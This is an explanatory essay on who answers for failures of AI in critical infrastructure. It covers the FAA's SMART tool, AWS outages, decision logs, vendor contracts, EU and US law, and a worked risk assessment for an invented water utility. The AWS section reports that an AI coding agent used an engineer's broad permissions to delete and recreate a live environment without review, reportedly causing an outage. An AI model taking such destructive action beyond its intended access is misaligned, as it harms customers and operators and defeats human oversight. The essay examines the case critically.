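The person who approved an AI's output may not be responsible for the result, though many operators assume so. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the nearest human in an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, even if that person had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The paper's main examples are the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. They illustrate the pattern, but a few chosen cases can't show how common it is.

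A later case fits the pattern only partly. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board put the driver's inattention first among the causes, but also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little to counter people's known tendency to stop watching automation. The driver had some control, so the blame was not misplaced, but the driver was the only party at fault to receive a criminal penalty.

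Each party's contribution to errors is sometimes easy to estimate. Suppose a dispatcher has to approve 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift, and checking one properly takes ten minutes. The dispatcher has time to check only 48 of them, or 20%. If 1% of recommendations are wrong and a proper check catches 80% of errors, about 2.0 errors per shift get through. With enough staff to check every recommendation, 0.48 would get through. The staffing decision therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the errors that get through, even though the dispatcher approved every recommendation.

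There is still good reason to require a named approver, because without one everybody can assume that somebody else checked. But people who approve outputs should answer only for what they had the information, time, skill and authority to do. Whoever set those conditions should answer for them, and at least one accountable person needs the power to change staffing, alter the AI's settings or switch it off.

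### The FAA's SMART system

The FAA's new planning tool, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), depends on the same assumption about approval. It combines about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and staffing, to predict congestion and suggest ways around it. It began operating in the Washington area on 21 September 2026 in "a limited mode" (Wilkinson, 2026, *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*). On 10 November the FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 regional control centres.

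In *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, Ortutay and Funk (2026) report that a team near Washington studies the data and sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which relays them to controllers for consideration. The head of Air Space Intelligence, which built SMART, said of the people who receive the system's advice that "they are the decider, they are the judge."

That may be true of the formal decision, but at least three groups handle each recommendation. In a letter of 9 October, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and how the FAA records such overrides. They had heard that some front-line staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. If so, those staff had little chance to learn when the tool is wrong.

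The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before nationwide use, but the expansion came on day 50. According to the FAA's published results, SMART helped reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes and about 80 gallons of fuel on each. These figures measure efficiency, but they don't show how many of the flights staff would have rerouted anyway or how often staff rejected the advice. Even if none of the 180 reroutes caused a safety problem, the rule of three would exclude only problem rates above about 1.7%.

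The nationwide ground stop came three days after the expansion, and officials traced it to work on a telecommunications network. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled out SMART the same evening because, as Ryan reports, it isn't connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft. The timing is only weak evidence against SMART. If an agency makes one major change a month, there is about a 10% chance that one fell within the three days before any given failure.

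Duffy was probably right, but "not connected to STARS or ERAM" rules out only one way the tool could have mattered. A full answer would need records for each possible way.

| Possible involvement | Records that would rule it out |
|---|---|
| SMART sent bad data into the controllers' systems | A diagram of its connections, checked against logs of actual network traffic |
| SMART, or the work of connecting it, added load to the network that failed | Traffic by source in the hours before the failure, and every change made at the 22 centres since 10 November |
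| SMART's advice made the disruption worse, for example by sending more flights into the affected airspace | The recommendations that staff accepted that day, and a simulation of the traffic without them |

A tool that only reads data still uses a network, so the FAA's later statement that SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system doesn't rule out that SMART overloaded the network. No public evidence suggests that it did, and the FAA's account of a router installation in Arkansas explains the flood of messages without SMART. The agency could remove the remaining doubt by letting an independent investigator examine the original logs.

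Lawmakers had raised concerns before the ground stop. On 13 October, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART. On 24 November, 24 of them wrote that they had received no "substantive information proving the system was properly validated" (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). They asked how air traffic control would continue if the software went down, cited reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout, and requested an answer by 30 November.

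In Bovens's terms, these lawmakers are a weak forum because, as members of the minority party, they can ask for information but can't issue subpoenas by themselves. The GAO has a legal right to see agency records but can't punish anyone. The most useful items on the lawmakers' October list are the formal decision to put SMART into service, the signed safety risk assessment, and the log of accepted and overridden recommendations. If the FAA followed its own process, these documents should already exist, and it could hand them over without waiting for an audit.

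### The disputed outage at Amazon Web Services

The FAA dispute is about whether an AI system was involved at all. In the case of a December 2025 outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, both sides accept that Amazon's AI coding agent, Kiro, was involved but disagree about whether to call it the cause. The main report is the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, which relies on four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a rebuttal the next day.

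| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | The rebuttal does not mention it |
| Duration | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Extent | One system that customers use to explore their costs | The same service, in one of 39 regions, with no customer inquiries |
| Permissions | The agent had the engineer's permissions, and nobody else had to approve the change | A misconfigured role gave broader access than expected |
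| Another AI-related incident | Employees describe an earlier one | It did not affect a customer-facing AWS service |

The two accounts are mostly compatible. An engineer had too much access, the agent used it to delete something, and no second person stopped it. Changing any one of these would probably have prevented the outage, so "user error" and "the AI did it" each explain only part of it. In its rebuttal, Amazon calls the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false", but it had also told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error". Both statements can be true if the earlier event affected only internal systems.

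The label matters because the engineer needs training if the cause is user error, but managers have to answer for it if the cause is the company's decision to let an agent act with an engineer's full permissions. Amazon seems to have seen an organisational problem too, since it required a second person's review for access to live systems. Employees also told the newspaper that the company had a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week.

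Amazon added that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any tool, and that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI. But The Register's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* notes that the company provided no data that would let outsiders check this. They would need to know how many changes involved AI as well as how many incidents did. For example, if AI tools were involved in 30% of changes and 50% of incidents, a change made with AI would be 2.3 times as likely to cause an incident as one made without it.

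A second dispute, in March 2026, was about the records themselves. Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, one lasting six hours. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document prepared for a meeting about these incidents. The first named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a run of incidents, and the second did not. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. The deletion could have been a cover-up or the correction of a mistake, and outsiders can't tell which without the evidence behind the first version.

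The cost-tracking service was not critical infrastructure, and its failure endangered nobody. But a power company that gave an agent its engineers' permissions would face the same argument after a blackout.

### What a decision record should contain

Suppose a power company's AI recommends closing a switch to send power around a fault. A dispatcher approves, a transformer overloads, and 2,300 customers lose power. An operator can settle most arguments about who must answer for such a failure if it has recorded the model version, the inputs, the output, the human action, the authority used and the outcome for each decision.

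| Item | Example entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 4.2 and its settings, installed on 3 March | Whether an update changed the advice |
| Inputs | Transformer at 71% of capacity, from a reading 14 minutes old | Whether the AI had wrong or stale data |
| Output | "Close switch 12", with a predicted load of 88%, as shown on the dispatcher's screen | Whether the AI was wrong or someone misread it |
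| Human action | Approved after nine seconds, with 11 other requests waiting | Whether the dispatcher had a real chance to check |
| Authority used | The dispatcher's login, under a rule allowing AI-advised switching below 90% load | Who permitted this kind of action |
| Outcome | Transformer tripped 26 minutes later, power restored after 50 minutes | Whether the action did harm |

If the company had only the fourth row, it would probably blame the dispatcher for approving a dangerous step in nine seconds. The second row shows that the screen didn't indicate the reading was old, so looking at it for longer would not have helped. Whoever designed that screen and whoever decided how many requests one dispatcher should handle have more to explain than the dispatcher.

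CISA and its partners want AI to have a separate identity in the log, which matters most with agents. If an agent uses an engineer's login, the record will name the engineer for everything the agent does. AWS previewed separate identities for AI agents in December 2026, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). With a language model, the operator also has to keep the full request, any documents the model retrieved and every command the model issued, because the operator may not be able to reproduce the answer later.

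A detector that misses a fault produces no alarm to log, so the operator should also store its scores and inputs at regular intervals. One 100-kilobyte record a minute comes to about 53 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Most of the cost comes from matching decisions to outcomes that may appear months later, and from protecting the personal data of customers and staff. Dispatchers who know that someone is timing their approvals may also wait a few seconds longer without checking anything.

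Lastly, the people under investigation should not be able to edit the evidence. An operator can store records in a system that allows additions but no deletions, and send copies to a separate department or an outside body. The system should also hold drafts of incident reviews, with the reason for each change.

### Securing the evidence from vendors

Much of this evidence is in the vendor's hands, and after an accident the vendor may have good reasons not to share it. The operator has the most bargaining power before it signs. A contract should require the vendor to:

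- give notice of any change to the model, and keep the old version available long enough for the operator to test the new one and replay past decisions;
- keep the logs for an agreed period and hand them over in a format that the operator can read without the vendor's software;
- supply preliminary facts within 24 hours of a serious incident, so that the operator can meet its own reporting deadlines;
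- let the operator, its regulator and independent investigators inspect the relevant records, including those held by subcontractors;
- waive any confidentiality clause that would stop the operator from telling a regulator or other customers about a dangerous fault.

A liability cap can leave the operator with most of the loss from an outage. If a vendor charges $200,000 a year and limits its liability to one year's fees, the operator bears 96% of the loss from a $5 million outage, and the vendor has little financial reason to prevent it. Raising the cap will usually raise the price, but this makes the risk visible when the operator compares bids.

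A small utility can't dictate terms to a large technology company, but it can buy jointly with other utilities or start from a standard text, such as the model clauses for public buyers of AI that the European Commission helped to develop. It should also test the vendor's promises. Before signing, and once a year after that, it can pick a past decision at random and ask for the complete record, since a vendor that can't produce one under normal conditions is unlikely to do so after a blackout.

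### What European law requires

The EU AI Act puts duties on "providers", who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and "deployers", who use them. For most infrastructure, the provider is the vendor and the deployer is the operator. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is meant to be a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The Act gives the example of a system that monitors water pressure. AI that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits is also high-risk, as is AI that sets priorities for emergency calls.

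These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers have since postponed them to 2 December 2027. AI inside products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Once the rules apply:

- the system has to log events automatically, and both vendor and operator have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- the vendor has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the operator has to assign that job to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it;
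- the vendor has to collect and analyse data on how the system performs in service, and the operator has to monitor it and tell the vendor about problems;
- the vendor has to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, but within ten if someone has died and within two for a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure.

An operator can itself become the provider. If it makes a general-purpose language model part of the safety system for its pumps, it gives the model a new high-risk purpose and takes on the vendor's duties.

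The Act leaves several gaps for infrastructure. A demand forecast that leads a grid operator to cut its reserve is probably not a safety component, so it could fall outside the high-risk rules. A 12-hour blackout might not count as an "irreversible" disruption, although any deaths it caused would still make it a serious incident. The vendor's duty to report also depends on a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the AI and the harm, and this is hard to establish without good logs. Systems on the market before the rules apply are exempt from most of them unless their design changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

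The Act gives people affected by infrastructure AI fewer rights than people affected by other high-risk systems. It lets people ask for an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, and requires public bodies to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it. Both provisions exempt the infrastructure category, so neither would help a village that always comes last in the repair schedule.

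Other EU rules already apply whether or not AI is involved. Under the NIS2 directive on cybersecurity, medium and large operators in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water must send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. These requirements cover failures of network and information systems as well as attacks.

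The revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone injured by a defective system can claim from its maker without proving negligence, which is close to what Nissenbaum recommended in 1996. The claimant must still show a defect, damage and a link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. Makers therefore have a strong reason to keep good records for much longer than six months, because claims can arise for ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear.

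The directive covers injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a factory's lost production, and it gives the utility no claim against its vendor. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over negligent use of AI but withdrew it in 2025, so those claims depend on each country's own law.

### What American law requires

The United States has no general federal law on AI in infrastructure. Federal agencies must follow a 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, which presumes that some uses of AI, including traffic control systems, are "high-impact". The lawmakers who wrote about SMART point out that this classification would require testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review and sufficient training for staff. They asked the FAA whether it had classed SMART as high-impact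 and, if not, for the written determination. The memorandum doesn't bind a private power company or a city's water department.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the state's power to restrict computing, but it also requires an operator whose critical infrastructure is controlled by AI to develop a reasonable risk management policy that considers a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply. The operator may write the policy after the AI is in service, when it is too late to record a baseline. The bill as introduced also required a way to shut the AI off and return to human control. Accounts of the law often mention this requirement, but the enacted text omits it.

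Sector rules provide some accountability. An electricity company has to tell the Department of Energy if 50,000 or more customers lose power for an hour, whatever the cause. Water systems that serve more than 3,300 people have to assess their risks every five years, including risks to computers and automated systems. Hospitals have to report deaths that a medical device may have caused, but this rule doesn't cover a prediction tool that isn't regulated as a device. Most of these duties start with visible harm. If AI has halved an operator's safety margin but hasn't yet caused an outage, none of them require the operator to report it.

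### Should operators have to report AI incidents?

The best argument for compulsory reporting is that pooled reports can reveal patterns of failure too rare for any one operator to detect. Suppose 500 utilities use the same controller, and at each one it fails dangerously about once in 200 years. Most will never see a failure, and one that does may treat it as a freak event. Across all 500, there would be about 2.5 failures a year, so a shared register would probably reveal the pattern within two years.

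Reporting takes staff away from other work, often during an emergency, and operators may have to describe one event to several authorities. The AI Act reduces this duplication by narrowing its reporting duty for vendors already subject to equivalent EU rules. Detailed reports could also show attackers where a system is weak. If lawyers can use every report against the person who filed it, staff will write less, or write defensively.

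The cost depends heavily on what operators have to report. If each of the 500 utilities has four near misses a year and each report takes 40 hours at $100 an hour, the total is $8 million a year. A one-hour form would cut that to $200,000. It makes sense to reserve the long investigation for events that did harm and use a short form for the rest.

The duty should also apply whenever AI was involved, not only when the operator decides that AI was the cause. Otherwise, a company that classes an outage as user error would have nothing to report. Since 2021, US road safety rules have required companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, whoever was at fault. Those reports count crashes but not miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate a crash rate. A register for infrastructure would also need to collect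 hours of operation or numbers of decisions.

Near misses probably need a different reporting system, because nobody outside the organisation would know if staff kept quiet. Aviation has had one since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers in the United States can report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations reported within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes. A dispatcher could use a similar scheme to report that a screen is showing old readings as current, before the error causes a power cut.

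## A worked assessment for a water utility

Northmere Water and all its figures are invented. The utility supplies 60,000 people in 25,000 homes, who use an average of 500 cubic metres an hour, or 700 in hot weather. Pumps lift the water to a hilltop tank with a usable volume of 6,000 cubic metres, and it flows down to the homes by gravity. A vendor offers AI software that would forecast demand and run the pumps when electricity is cheap. It would also let the water level in the tank fall much lower than staff do now.

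### The outcome, the baseline and the proposed change

Northmere measures its service outcome in customer-hours without water. At baseline, staff never let the tank fall below 4,000 cubic metres, a level they call the floor. They also fill it when forecasters warn of a storm, although no written procedure requires it.

The AI may decide when each pump runs and, within limits, how full the tank is. It may not control water treatment, open valves or change the floor. Northmere spends $400,000 a year on electricity. The vendor expects the AI to save 9% of that, or $36,000, if Northmere lowers the floor to 2,000 cubic metres, and 5%, or $20,000, if it doesn't. Lowering the floor would therefore save an extra $16,000 a year, or 64 cents per home.

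A 9% saving is plausible. In *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems*, Kley-Holsteg (2026) simulated price-aware pumping with data from a German water supplier and estimated savings of up to 9%, or about €236,000 a year. The baseline was a conventional operator who ignores hourly prices and refills the tank to about 68% overnight. The estimate comes from 100 sampled periods on a simplified network, and Kley-Holsteg notes that the saving comes with somewhat more operational risk.

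### Tracing unsafe commands

Northmere then uses system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, to look for ways the AI's commands could do harm. STPA treats safety as a problem of control, because a system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of brake pedals that broke in flight simulators but not in real aircraft. The simulator software left out the slight dip pilots feel when a plane stops, so they braked harder and longer.

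The method has four steps:

1. **Name the losses and hazards.** A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in worst-case conditions. Northmere's main hazard is a tank too low to last until the pumps restart. The losses are homes without water and hydrants that firefighters can't use.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This shows who or what gives each command, and what information comes back. The AI commands the pumps, a gauge reports the tank level, and staff can override the AI.
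3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team asks about four ways it could be unsafe.
4. **Explain how each one could happen.** The causes may include bad data, missing requirements or a command that the equipment doesn't carry out.

For the command to run the pumps, the third step gives this:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example at Northmere |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The AI leaves the pumps off while the tank is at its floor |
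| Given when harmful | The AI runs the pumps into a main that a crew has opened for repair |
| Given too early or too late | The AI starts the pumps after a hot evening's demand has already outrun them |
| Stopped too soon or kept on too long | The AI stops at 5 a.m., when prices rise, with too little water for the day |

The fourth step reveals three problems. A float switch is supposed to start the pumps at the floor whatever the AI commands, but it uses the same gauge as the AI, so one stuck gauge would make both fail. The AI also receives no storm warnings, so it wouldn't fill the tank before a storm, as staff do by unwritten habit. Finally, electricity is often most expensive when the grid is short of power. The AI would therefore tend to run the tank down when a power cut is more likely.

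Northmere gives the float switch its own gauge and adds storm warnings to the rules for filling the tank. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, so Northmere can't remove an unsafe command from the list just because a safeguard exists. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely each problem is or how much water would be lost, so Northmere has to estimate both in the next steps.

### Hours of stored water

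Dividing the volume in the tank by hourly demand gives the time the town could last with no pumping.

| Tank level | Normal demand (500 an hour) | Hot weather (700 an hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Full: 6,000 cubic metres | 12 hours | 8.6 hours |
| Present floor: 4,000 | 8 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Proposed floor: 2,000 | 4 hours | 2.9 hours |

Researchers make very different assumptions about how much stored water is enough. Kley-Holsteg sets the minimum at enough to meet roughly an hour of unusually high demand with no inflow, which is safe only if someone can restore supply within that hour. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, keep tanks at least half full for emergencies. To choose between these limits, Northmere needs to know how long its own recovery takes as well as the tank's size.

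### Drift alarms

Northmere tracks three daily readings, each on a pair of CUSUM charts: the error in the demand forecast, the error in the predicted tank level, and the gap between water pumped and water used. With the settings from the section on drift (k = 0.5 and h = 5), the charts together give a false alarm about every five months and take about ten days to detect a shift of one standard deviation. To catch sudden trouble, a separate alarm sounds if any hourly forecast misses by more than four standard deviations. If errors follow a bell curve, this alarm would go off by chance about once every 22 months.

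That makes about three false alarms a year. After each alarm, the tank goes back to the old floor until an engineer finds the cause. If the check takes three days, a false alarm costs about $130 in lost savings. Northmere could therefore afford more sensitive charts, as long as its staff would still take the alarms seriously.

### Replaying a drought, a burst main and a power cut

Northmere has records of one past event of each kind. Engineers feed the AI the data available at the time, then calculate what would have happened to the tank. They assume hot weather and a tank already at its floor when the event starts.

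In the drought, the river can supply only 675 cubic metres an hour, so the tank loses 25 an hour for the three days restrictions take to reduce demand. The burst main leaks 600 an hour for three hours, and even with the pumps at their full 800 an hour, the tank loses 500 an hour. In the power cut, no water comes in until a mobile generator is running the pumps, which Northmere's supplier has promised within two and a half hours.

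| Event | Water lost from the tank | Left, present floor | Left, proposed floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drought | 25 × 72 = 1,800 | 2,200 | 200 |
| Burst main | 500 × 3 = 1,500 | 2,500 | 500 |
| Power cut | 700 × 2.5 = 1,750 | 2,250 | 250 |

The gauge can be wrong by 100 cubic metres, and every result leaves more than that. On paper, the lower floor passes.

Three past events don't cover the worst that could happen, though. Ürkmez and colleagues tested five pump schedulers, all conventional optimisers without machine learning, on a model of the water network in Randers, Denmark. Three of them planned with a fixed safety margin and broke no tank limits in 100 simulated days with normal errors, or in 100 more with challenging ones. When the errors took their worst values every hour, each of the three broke the limits more than 2,000 times.

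A fourth scheduler, which planned in advance how to correct for errors, broke no limits even then. On normal days it cost 3.2% more than the cheapest scheduler that stayed within the limits. But when the researchers added demand forecast errors to the worst case, it also broke the limits more than 2,000 times, because the pumps could no longer catch up.

Northmere's pumps have the same weakness. In hot weather they can lift only 100 cubic metres an hour more than the town uses, so a tank that has fallen to 2,000 cubic metres needs 20 hours to get back to 4,000. If a second problem occurred the next day, the tank could still be low.

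### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the AI receives live data and produces schedules, but nobody uses them. Northmere runs it this way from May to October, while staff operate the pumps as before.

Unused schedules are easier to judge here than in many other cases because residents use about the same amount of water regardless of when the pumps run. Engineers can calculate the water level the AI's schedule would have produced by taking the starting level, adding what the AI would have pumped, and subtracting what people used.

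The calculated level never goes below the proposed floor in 184 days. By the rule of three, that rules out only breach rates above 1.6% a day, or about six a year. The AI would have taken the tank below 2,500 cubic metres for about 20 hours a week, mostly on weekday evenings, which is a more useful finding. Shadow mode can't show how staff would behave after a year of leaving the pumps to the AI.

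### A day without the AI

Northmere therefore holds an unannounced drill on a Sunday in winter, with the tank full. Staff run the pumps by hand for 24 hours, part of that time on the mobile generator. They do it well, but they still run the pumps by hand every day, so Northmere will repeat the drill twice a year if it adopts the AI.

The generator takes five hours to be delivered and connected. The supplier's driver arrives an hour late, and the only employee who has ever connected the generator has retired. At hot-weather demand, the town would use 3,500 cubic metres in that time. It would have 500 cubic metres left if storage started at the present floor, but would be without water for more than two hours if storage started at the proposed floor.

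### Who decides, who can stop it and what is logged

The operations director sets the floor, signs the final decision and answers for both to the drinking-water regulator. Any shift leader can switch the AI off without asking permission. A named engineer receives the drift alarms, and the purchasing and maintenance teams must tell that engineer about new meters or pumps. The vendor must give two weeks' notice of an update so that Northmere can repeat the replays.

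The log holds the six items of a decision record listed in the section on accountability. It also counts the times the float switch overrides the AI. Each override is a near miss that no customer would notice, and a rising count would be a sign that Northmere was relying increasingly on a single switch.

### The decision rule

Northmere wrote its rule before the tests, so that nobody could adjust it to fit the results. The rule compares the proposed floor with a required floor:

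required floor = largest water loss in any replay + gauge error

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Reject | The AI makes the service worse than the baseline even at the old floor, or saves too little to be worth running |
| Restrict to advice | The AI's schedules are useful, but the float switch or the staff can't reliably take over from it |
| Adopt, with the old margin kept | Takeover works, but the required floor is higher than the proposed one |
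| Adopt | Takeover works, and the proposed floor is at least as high as the required one |

With the generator time from the drill, the required floor is 3,500 + 100 = 3,600 cubic metres. That is above the proposed 2,000 and below the present 4,000, so Northmere adopts the AI and keeps the present floor. It could lower the floor to 3,600, but then it would have nothing spare for an event it hasn't thought of.

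The verdict depends on how long the generator took in the drill. If it had taken the promised two and a half hours, the drought would have set the required floor, at 1,900 cubic metres, and Northmere would have adopted the whole proposal. The break-even time is 2 hours 43 minutes. If the generator had taken six hours, the required floor would have been 4,300 cubic metres, and Northmere would have had too little water in reserve even without the AI.

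The risk matters even if long power cuts are rare. Suppose a five-hour cut happens once in ten years, and the tank is below five hours' normal supply for 20 of the 168 hours in a week. If the two are unrelated, the town runs dry from this cause about once in 84 years. But they are related, because high prices and power cuts can both come from a strained grid, so the risk is probably higher. A hot-weather failure would also mean about 54,000 customer-hours without water, which is a lot to risk for a saving of 64 cents per home a year. A faster generator contract would be a better way to get the extra saving if it costs less than $16,000 a year.

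### Recording the result as a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British regulators have long required safety cases in industries such as offshore oil and gas. Northmere's might begin like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| The tank outlasts a power cut in hot weather | Tank volume, demand records, generator drill | There has been only one drill |
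| The pumps start at the floor whatever the AI commands | Tests of the float switch with its own gauge | Nobody has tested it during a storm |
| Staff can run the service without the AI | A 24-hour drill | They were still in daily practice |
| Northmere would notice drift | CUSUM charts on three readings | A small shift could last for weeks |

A regulator can use the table to question a particular claim instead of the general statement that the AI is safe. Northmere also needs to record which events would make the case expire, such as a model update or a change of generator supplier.

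Leveson and others have criticised safety cases for inviting confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years.

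STPA helps with this because analysts start by identifying how the system could do harm. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that a safety case can't give high assurance without a systematic search for hazards. But the people doing the search may still want the project to go ahead. Northmere could pay an engineer from a neighbouring utility to spend a week writing the case against adoption, and require the operations director to answer it in writing. The engineer could start with the column of weakest points.

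### How this compares with official methods

No official document yet gives a water utility a procedure like this one. NIST, which already has a general framework for managing AI risks, plans a version for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposed in April that this version cover graceful degradation (getting worse gradually and visibly instead of failing at once), fail-safe operation, rigorous testing, old equipment and limited resources. One of the note's examples is an optimisation system that alerts supervisors as conditions get worse, which is close to what Northmere needs.

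Sheh and Stanley promise "practical, actionable, and measurable steps", but their concept note is a two-page plan with no tests or thresholds. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the concept note but no draft of the profile. Sheh and Stanley are asking for examples and gaps in existing guidance, so a utility that has done its own assessment could usefully send it in.

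Other official documents cover parts of the work:

- The joint guidance from CISA and its partners asks for thresholds but doesn't set them.
- NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026) adds water and wastewater systems in a draft that was open for comment until 30 November. It deals with security, so it would help Northmere protect the pump controls from attackers but not choose a floor.
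- Bartram (2009) explains the World Health Organization's water safety plans, in which a utility looks for hazards from the river to the tap and checks that its controls work. A utility with such a plan already has a team and a list of hazards, and can add the AI's commands to it.
- OCC (2026), from the US regulator of national banks, gives bank examiners a framework for AI that includes risk tiers, performance monitoring, testing, resilience and auditability. Water regulators could copy much of the structure, though a bank has no equivalent of a tank level.

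There is also a wide gap in guidance on what to do after something goes wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between developers, deployers and users as areas for future work. Until someone settles these issues, Northmere has to rely on its contract.

### "Small utilities can't afford this"

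The full assessment is expensive. Hazard studies of water equipment work best with six to nine people, according to WaterTechOnline's *Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP) for water systems*, which covers an older method than STPA. If Northmere spends 60 working days at $500 each, the assessment costs $30,000, equal to 18 months of the savings it can expect at the old floor. A utility a tenth of its size would need 15 years to recover the same cost.

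*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* notes that analysts can begin with the worst losses and stop before completing the full analysis. It cites a Google pilot in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. Google judged in hindsight that finding them at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That judgement is about Google's own computing services, and ten person-months of part-time work is still far more than a village water scheme could manage. But most of Northmere's effort went into deciding whether it could safely hold less water, and an operator that keeps its old margin can skip much of that work.

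### "Assessment delays real benefits"

This objection is right that waiting has drawbacks. Six months in shadow mode costs Northmere about $10,000 in savings that were possible at the old floor. If the tank had been running dry every summer because staff misjudged demand, the delay could also leave homes without water.

Northmere can avoid most of the delay by separating the two decisions. Once the float switch has its own gauge, staff can start following the AI's advice at the old floor within weeks while they collect evidence about the lower one. Only the last $16,000 a year has to wait for the replays and the drill. Pendleton and colleagues argue more broadly that AI investment has enough momentum to absorb the cost of making AI resilient.

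### A reduced version for a small operator

Suppose a village scheme supplies 3,000 people, who use 35 cubic metres an hour in hot weather, and never lets its tank fall below 200. One or two people could do the following in about a week:

1. Keep the old floor, and fit a float switch with its own gauge to start the pumps there.
2. Divide the floor by hot-weather demand, which gives 5.7 hours here. Time how long it really takes to restore pumping after a power cut. If it takes longer than 5.7 hours, raise the floor before buying any AI.
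3. Ask the four STPA questions about the commands to start and stop the pumps.
4. Use the AI only for advice for the first three months, including some hot weather if possible.
5. Run the pumps by hand for one day every three months, sometimes at a weekend.
6. Write one page that names who can switch the AI off and how, and keep a log of tank levels and commands.

If the vendor's tool works only with a lower floor, the village should reject it. The village should also check whether it needs AI. At a twentieth of Northmere's size, it would save about $1,000 a year at the old floor, which is less than the cost of the week of staff time. A timer that runs the pumps at night might save nearly as much.
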